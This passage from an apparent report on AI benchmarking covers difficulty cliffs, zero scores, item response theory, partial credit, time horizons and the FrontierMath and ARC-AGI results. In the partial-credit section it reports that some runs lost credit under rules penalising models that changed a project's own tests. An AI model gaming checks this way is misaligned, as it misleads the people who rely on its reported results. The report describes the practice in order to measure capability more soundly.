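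The Manufactoria result is strong evidence against the general claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond the original model's limits. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' narrower finding about the methods in use in early 2025, because the DELTA team needed partial credit to get started. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. That fits most of these experiments, but it is hard to know in advance how close a model that scores zero is.

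### A worked case from quantum field theory

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on problems in quantum field theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles. Google's Gemini models generated the problems in easy, medium and hard sets. Easy and medium problems each contain one task and some guidance, while hard problems contain two to five tasks (2.8 on average) and little guidance. The model answers with a Python function, which a program compares with the reference solution on several inputs.

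The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO on the easy set and another on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. The table shows the average success rate per attempt on 80 new problems from each set.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 26.7% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems | 54.1% | 43.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on easy problems | 58.4% | 45.4% | 0.5% |

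Training on easy problems improved results on medium problems as much as training on medium problems did. With supervised fine-tuning, it worked better (45.4% against 40.0% on the medium set). But both models still scored near zero on the hard set. Woodward and colleagues call this a "hard reasoning barrier", and supervised training on hard problems didn't get the model past it either.

The drop on hard problems can't be a fundamental limit for language models in general, because the team kept only hard problems that GPT-5 had solved at least once in three attempts. Part of the drop comes from combining several tasks into one problem. If each task were as difficult as a medium problem and all of them had to be right, the untrained model would solve about 0.267^2.8, or 2.5%, of the hard problems. It solved only 0.3%, so the individual tasks must be harder as well.

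The same calculation suggests that reinforcement learning helped more with the hard problems than the scores make it seem. The rise in success rate from 0.3% to 1.2% corresponds to a rise from about 13% to 21% per task, a factor of 1.6, which is the same as on the medium set. The estimate is rough because it treats the tasks as independent and equally difficult. It also doesn't fit the results of supervised fine-tuning, which raised the medium score slightly more but the hard score much less.

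Reinforcement learning also carried over better to human-written problems, raising scores by 5.6 to 5.9 points on three collections, compared with 0.4 to 3.3 points for supervised fine-tuning. On the 20 easy problems where reinforcement learning helped most, the trained model's failed attempts contained fewer factual errors, such as a misremembered identity, but about as many mathematical ones. If the same is true of the hard set, slips in long calculations may account for a large part of the remaining errors.

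Even the small gain on the hard set, from a success rate of 0.3% to 1.2%, could make further training easier. The researchers used groups of 32 attempts, so at most 9% of groups on hard problems would contain a success at the lower rate, compared with up to 32% at the higher rate. Training on easy problems first and then hard ones might therefore work where starting with the hard ones would fail.

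## What a block of zeros does to comparisons between models

Training on easy quantum field theory problems raised a small model's success rate on hard ones from 0.3% to 1.2%. One attempt at each of the 80 hard problems could easily have missed this improvement. If the problems were all equally hard, the untrained model would have scored zero 79% of the time and the trained one 38% of the time. A benchmark with a difficulty cliff produces many such zeros, which make it hard to tell which of two models is better.

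### Zero out of 60

A model that fails 60 problems may still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing n independent problems is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Problems, all failed | Upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 60% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 60 | 6% |
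| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

Suppose one model solves 0.1% of a certain kind of problem and another solves 1%. The second solves ten times as many, but on a test of 60 problems both will score zero about 52% of the time.

Even a gap between two models' scores can be weak evidence that one is better. Suppose one model solves five of the 60 problems and the other solves none. If the two were equally good, each success would be equally likely to come from either model, and the chance that all five would come from the same one is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%. By the usual 5% standard, the difference would be statistically significant with six successes against zero, but not with five.

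### More attempts or more problems?

Running the same 60 problems 100 times gives 6,000 results, and with n = 6,000 the upper bound would be only 0.06%. But that calculation assumes that the model has the same chance on every problem. In general, if a test has m problems and the model makes k attempts at each, the variance of its average score is

(V + W/k) / m

V is the variance of the success rate from problem to problem, and W is the average random variation between attempts at the same problem. More attempts per problem reduce only the contribution from W, while more problems reduce both contributions. In the extreme case where a model always solves 2% of problems and never solves the rest, about 30% of 60-problem tests would contain nothing it can solve, and repeating the test would not help.

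Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 software-engineering tasks from the freelancing company Toptal. The uncertainty from rerunning the same tasks was ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, less than the ±3.3 to ±5.5 points from the choice of tasks.

Extra attempts are still useful when the model has a small but real chance of solving the test problems. If the rates of 0.1% and 1% applied to every problem, 6,000 attempts by each model would produce about 6 successes for one and 60 for the other. The main drawback is the expense, as 100 passes through LiveCodeBench Pro with o4-mini-high would have cost about $20,000.

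Allowing many attempts can also change which model comes first. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The first count matters more to someone who can check several answers and pick the best, and the second to someone who needs a single attempt to work.

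### How much a problem reveals

The logistic success curve comes from item response theory, which exam researchers developed to compare students who had taken different tests. In its two-parameter version, each problem has a difficulty and a discrimination a, which researchers estimate from a table of which models solved it. They can then estimate the ability of a new model from its results on any of those problems. If the model's chance of solving a problem is P, how precisely that problem measures ability depends on its information:

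I = a²P(1 − P)

The information from different problems adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Information is greatest when P is 50%, because the result is hardest to predict then. The table shows how information declines for a = 1.5.

| Difficulty above the model's ability | Chance of success | Information | Compared with a problem at the model's level |
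|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | |
| 1 | 18% | 0.34 | 1.7 times less |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.10 | 5.5 times less |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.024 | 23 times less |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.006 | 101 times less |

Suppose a benchmark has 20 problems at a model's level and 60 that are three units harder. The 20 easier problems alone give a standard error of 0.30, and adding the other 60 reduces it only to 0.28. If those 60 had also been at the model's level, the standard error would have been 0.15.

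If every model scores zero above the easy tier, the ranking depends only on that tier. The other problems lower everyone's percentage without changing the order. A benchmark with 80 problems may therefore compare models no more precisely than one with 20.

Problems that are too easy cause the same loss, because P(1 − P) is the same at 1% and 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The post measures general capability on a scale where the leading models gain about 14 points a year. A score of 50% would locate a model to within 0.75 points on that scale, but a score of 95% would locate it only to within 4 points. By the same formula, a score of 5% would be as imprecise as 95%. According to the post, its assumption of constant noise is poor near both ends.

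### Giving each model different problems

If problems are most informative near a model's own level, stronger and weaker models should get different ones. Some computerised exams do this with people. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models. After every answer, their method estimates the new model's ability and chooses the question that is most informative at that level.

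They tested it on six benchmarks, using versions of six models saved at different points in their initial training. Rank error in the table is the average distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that measures the same ability. Fluctuation is how much scores jump around from one saved version to the next.

| Measure and number of questions | Random questions, percentage correct | Random questions, estimated ability | Adaptive questions, estimated ability |
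|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With only 10 questions, estimating ability and choosing questions adaptively both helped a lot. With 500, adaptive choice hardly improved the ranking but still halved the fluctuation. The method also avoids questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. In tests of 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, random selection included an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection.

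This is good evidence that a benchmark with plenty of suitable questions can be much shorter. The method doesn't solve the problem of a cliff, because it can only choose from existing questions. Hofmann and colleagues point out that it assigns effectively the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models solved. A new model that is better than all of them will quickly reach these questions, and the method's difficulty estimates don't distinguish those that are slightly too hard for it from those that are far too hard. The estimates therefore need regular updates with results from newer models.

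Adaptive testing also relies more on the assumption that one number describes a model's ability. Under the two-parameter curve, the model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. Real models don't always behave like this. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. If two such models answered different questions, part of the difference in their estimated abilities could come from which questions each one got.

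### Partial credit

Under all-or-nothing grading, a nearly correct program and an empty file both score zero. Partial credit can separate them without adding tasks to the benchmark. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the engineer who wrote each task also wrote a list of weighted checks, typically ten, most of which run the code. A task can enter the benchmark only if the untouched project scores 0 and the engineer's own solution scores 1.

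| Model | Runs with full credit | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% |

With all-or-nothing grading, the bottom four models would all score between 1% and 4%, and Gemini would be less than a point ahead of DeepSeek. With partial credit, Gemini is clearly ahead of the other three. Of the 699 combinations of a model and a task, only 26 earned full credit in every run and only 14 earned zero in every run.

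But someone has to decide how much each check is worth, and a model can earn points for a change that nobody could use. Vrdoljak and colleagues try to prevent this with two extra rules. Failing an essential check caps the score, for example at 60%, and breaking certain conditions, for example by changing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. About one run in ten lost credit this way. The two columns still measure different things. An employer who wants finished work may care more that Claude Opus 5.5 completes about a quarter of its runs than that it averages 67.3%.

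Models can still all score near zero when a benchmark gives partial credit. On the hardest task, which involves a compiler, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%, so that task is almost as useless for ranking them as one on which they all scored zero.

### Adding problems of intermediate difficulty

The most direct remedy is to write problems whose difficulty falls between the hardest tier that models solve and the easiest tier they don't. With a = 1.5, a problem one unit above a model's ability carries about 14 times as much information as one three units above it. But if the number of problems is fixed, spacing them more closely in difficulty narrows the range of abilities that the benchmark can measure. The table compares two ways of placing four tiers of 20 problems.

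| Difficulties of the four tiers | Standard error for a model of ability 0 | Standard error for a later model of ability 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.22 | 1.26 |
| 0, 3, 6, 9 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The closely spaced test is slightly better for today's model but almost useless for the later one, which would solve nearly every problem. The widely spaced test works equally well for both models. A designer who wants precision as well as range needs more problems.

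In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the cost of writing a useful problem rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write one that is hard enough for the best models and still has an answer others can check. They assume this in their formal model rather than derive it. The assumption is plausible for expert-level questions, but less so for puzzles that a program can enlarge automatically.

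### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Combining benchmarks can also help compare models that score at the floor or ceiling of one of them. If a weak model scores zero on a hard benchmark and a strong model gets everything right on an easy one, the two can be compared through a third model with middling scores on both benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index, according to its *Overview*.

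The index treats each benchmark much like a single exam question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which replace a question's difficulty and discrimination in the logistic curve. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

The slope determines how long a benchmark remains useful. Epoch AI compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, an equally difficult set of visual puzzles. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, they cross this range in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A scale that joins several benchmarks can show a trend over such a period that no single benchmark could.

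A score of exactly zero still contributes very little to the index. Epoch AI replaces it with 0.1% because its statistical model can't handle a true zero, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. If every model scored zero on a benchmark, the index could show that the benchmark was hard, but not how hard or which model came closest to solving it.

Even with 41 benchmarks, the order of the top four models is quite uncertain. In data from 1 September 2026, they scored between 161.1 and 162.5, each with a 90% interval of about three points either way.

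Combining so many tests also hides differences in what models are good at. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single difficulty scale can't work for both people and models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and it proposes four scales instead. Four scales describe strengths and weaknesses better, but each needs enough informative scores of its own, and models with many zeros may not have them.

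### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete a task. It fits a logistic curve to a model's success against the logarithm of that time. For a task that takes people time t, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model may finish much faster or slower.

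Progress on this measure has been very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the update, cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

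METR's time-horizon estimates have become less precise as models have approached the ceiling of its tests. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark with few very long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Even the larger set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

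The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If the researchers had recorded only whether each one was useful, this task would have produced another block of zeros.

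Long tasks are scarce because timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This widened the intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

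The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's 228 tasks with item response theory and estimated the shape of the relationship between time and difficulty from the data. For the AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

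### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. He suggested that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length h:

P = 2^(−t/h)

This is the accumulation formula s^n with minutes in place of steps. Success is 80% when t is 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares Ord's curve with a logistic curve for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and β = 1.

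| Length of task | Logistic curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two curves give similar predictions for short tasks but very different ones for long tasks. In a tier of 20 eight-hour tasks, the logistic curve predicts about two successes, while under Ord's curve the most likely number is zero. Whether a benchmark of long tasks has a cliff can therefore depend on which curve is right, and that is hard to tell because there are so few long tasks.

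Ord's curve fitted METR's early results fairly well. METR first estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, close to the 19 minutes Ord's formula predicts. The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. Fithian's flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with a constant chance of failure per minute. Under that assumption, a model that solves 50% of 30-minute tasks should solve 95% of two-minute tasks, so the two lengths should not be almost equally difficult.

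Ord's idea could still be right for individual tasks. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If each task has its own constant failure rate, average success falls quickly at first, as the model fails the tasks that are hardest for it, then more slowly. This would make the 80% horizon less than a third of the 50% horizon, as METR found for both models.

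### Why keep problems that nobody solves?

A designer could save money by dropping unsolved tiers, which add so little information, but the benchmark would then miss a later model's first success on them. If Sharma and Chopra had removed the 60 problems per language that no model solved in March 2026, EsoLang-Bench could not have shown an agent solving 319 of 320 problems three months later, or the wide gap between that agent and weaker ones.

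A first success can be strong evidence of a model's ability. In a tier of 20 problems, each with a discrimination of 1.5, a model whose ability is six units below the tier's difficulty has a 0.25% chance of solving at least one problem. A model two units below has a 62% chance, which is about 250 times higher.

That calculation assumes the success is genuine. A leaked solution or a faulty grader could also produce an apparent success, and these explanations become relatively likely when real successes are very rare. Before treating a first success as evidence of new ability, researchers should read the solution and test the model on fresh problems of the same difficulty. They can keep the cost down by running the unsolved tier only on new models that do unusually well on the tiers below it.

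## What became of two earlier boundaries: research mathematics and ARC puzzles

Leading models scored at or close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmarks were first released. Their makers kept testing new models, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved almost everything in both. Better models account for much of the rise, but a corrected answer key also raised scores on Tier 4, and a different harness raised them on ARC-AGI-3.

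### The hardest tier of FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from original problems by research mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The base set, Tiers 1–3, originally had 300 problems. Tier 4 added 50 harder ones in mid-2025. Each came out of several weeks of research by a professor or postdoc, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Digital Applied. Two of the 50 are public, so Tier 4 scores came from the other 48.

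The model can reason at length and run Python, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. Each problem is worth one point, with no partial credit. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives a limit of one million tokens per problem. Epoch AI had raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens.

| Date | Version of the test | Model | Tier 4 score |
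|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First | Grok 4 | 2% |
| Autumn 2025 | First | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Late 2025 | First | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | First | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | First | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 | Second | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| September 2026 | Second | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |

Grok 4 scored 2% by solving one of the 48 problems, and connection errors affected eight of its attempts. Later scores rose by a few problems at a time. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by March 2026 all models together had solved 20 of the 48 problems.

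Some of the solved problems were easier than their authors intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch AI allows web searches, so the solution counts, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have done the research itself.

Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

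### Errors in the answer key

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

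Human reviewers had earlier estimated that about 5% of problems needed correcting, according to Digital Applied. The much higher figure came from an audit that used AI.

A wrong answer key can produce the same scores as a fundamental limit on what models can do. A model that solves the problem scores zero, and so does every better model after it. Pass@k stays at zero for every k, because the answers are too complicated for extra attempts to match the wrong key by chance.

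Errors in FrontierMath probably affected one of Epoch AI's own estimates. In October 2025, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined repeated runs on Tiers 1–3. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that the models were close to a ceiling. Models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once. The audit later found errors in 43% of the problems, which leaves 57% without errors. The match is partly luck, since some errors may not have stopped a right answer from scoring. Even so, wrong answer keys could account for much of the apparent ceiling.

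When several models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of one of its public problems. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. Models are unlikely to agree on a twelve-digit number by accident. In the same month, Epoch AI fixed the grader for a Tier 4 problem and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three levels of effort had already solved it.

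The errors were slightly less common in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1–3, so they don't explain why Tier 4 was harder. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first version of Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4.

### Correction or better models?

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the second version and the rankings were similar. To see how much of the rise came from the correction, we need the same system's score on both versions. Digital Applied collected two such pairs from other published results.

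If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were among the 48 private ones, and no model could score on any of them, then every original success came from the other 29. For a system that does equally well on the repaired problems, the correction alone should bring its score to roughly its number of original successes divided by 29.

| System | First version | Second version | Expected from correction alone |
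|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35% (17 of 48) | 72.5% | 59% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% | 79% |

The correction can explain all of the AI co-mathematician's gain and about 60% of GPT-5.5's. Chance could account for the rest, because each score on the second version has a standard error of about seven points. The test settings may also have differed. Google's system made its first attempt without the computing limits that applied to other models.

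Claude Fable 5 was scored only on the second version, where it solved 36 of 41 private problems. In the worst case, it would have failed all 12 corrected problems under the old answer key and all seven that Epoch AI removed, leaving it with 24 of 48, or 50%. The correction therefore accounts for at most 38 of the 86 points between Grok 4 and Fable 5. At least 48 points came from better models, helped by the larger token limit.

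Scores kept rising after the correction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 40 of the 41 problems in the second version (97.6%), in a test OpenAI ran itself. With only one problem left, Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. There is also no longer a cliff between the tiers, since Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

A high score on Tier 4 does not show that a model can match mathematicians at research, because FrontierMath checks only the final answer. On the day Epoch AI released the second version, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen mathematical problems.

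### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can learn something new from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

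Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two more versions. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three.

| Version | What it tests | Early scores | Score of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a rule; about 30 seconds per puzzle for people | About 20%, winner of a 2020 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combining several rules; about 5 minutes for people | 24%, winner of the 2025 competition | 95.0% |
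| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learning a game without instructions | 0.1–0.5%, leading models | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

Different methods raised the scores at different times. The winner of the 2020 ARC competition searched through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. In 2024, test-time training raised the competition record on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5%. This method adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress by reasoning at length before answering.

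A team from Nvidia won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with a small model, synthetic puzzles and test-time training. ARC Prize lists the cost as $0.20 per puzzle. General-purpose models have since scored much higher on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Chollet and the foundation see two separate advances. In their view, models that answer without reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, which is why making them larger did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models can adapt to new puzzles, but only in subjects they know well and can get exact feedback on. They think a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge in a way that a person's does not.

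The foundation also believes that developers trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

### Games without instructions

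ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so that practising on the public games helps less.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. The human score of 100% that the foundation reports therefore doesn't mean that an average person solves every game.

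The scoring heavily penalises extra actions. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model earns about (h/a)² for that level, so taking twice as many actions as the person earns only 25%. The test stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the person. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

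A model that completed only the first level of every such game would score 6.7% if it took as many actions as the human baseline, 1.7% if it took twice as many, and 0.27% if it took five times as many. The scores of 0.1–0.5% at launch are therefore consistent with a model completing quite a few first levels.

Still, the models of spring 2026 didn't understand the games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. Opus 4.7 also completed the first level of a game while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second because it kept acting on a mistaken theory.

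Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher soon afterwards. Before those results, the earlier errors could easily have been mistaken for a basic inability to learn how a new world works.

### Memory between moves

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Costs are for all 55 games, rounded to the nearest $100.

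| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra could therefore learn the games, but most of its failures with the standard harness had to do with losing too much of its earlier work between moves. OpenAI says it did not aim the harness changes specifically at ARC-AGI-3.

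The harness doesn't explain the whole rise since spring, because Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness is far above anything earlier models achieved. Scores from a harness made for particular games can also be misleading. At launch, one built by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, and its best run with the standard harness cost about $475. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

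The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a step change but not artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

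A more sceptical explanation is that developers prepared their models for this kind of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic did not explain the jump in July and suggests targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games, a risk the foundation also recognises. The scores and replays do not show how much of the gain came from such practice.

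Gains on one kind of ARC puzzle need not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% and 30.2%. Training on ARC-like grids could explain the drop, as could a real difference between solving a fixed puzzle and exploring a game.

### Are these two cases typical?

Scores rose from near zero to near 100% in little more than a year on Tier 4 and in about six months on ARC-AGI-3. These two benchmarks are not a random sample of hard tests, so scores beyond a new cliff may not rise as quickly.

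Designers often choose problems because current models fail them, as with Humanity's Last Exam, and when scores start at zero, any change has to be a rise. The ARC Prize Foundation says its series is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, and that it needs new versions as the gap changes.

Designers also tend to choose problems that someone has already solved. Each FrontierMath problem came with an answer, and at least two people had finished each ARC-AGI-3 game. This rules out tasks that are impossible for everyone, but not tasks that are impossible only for language models. The two benchmarks are therefore a fair test of claims that language models can't do something people can.

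Developers also have a reason to train for well-known benchmarks, so models may cross a boundary on a famous test sooner than an equally difficult one in a field where good training data is expensive or nobody has built an automatic grader.

Finally, people are more likely to hear about boundaries that fell, because developers announce new records but usually don't announce another zero. For example, they often leave out the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, and the near-zero scores on FormulaOne date from July 2025. Suppose that 40 out of 100 unsolved tiers fall within a year, and that people report on 36 of those 40 but only 12 of the other 60. A reader who sees only these reports might conclude that 75% of such boundaries fall within a year, when the true figure is 40%.

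Models got past the Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 boundaries, so neither was a fundamental limit. The selection effects don't change that conclusion, but they matter when someone uses these cases to predict what will happen to a different boundary. A list of unsolved problems drawn up in advance, with every later success and failure recorded, would be a better basis for prediction.

### Still near zero in late 2026

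Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal.

The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run code and consult a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access.

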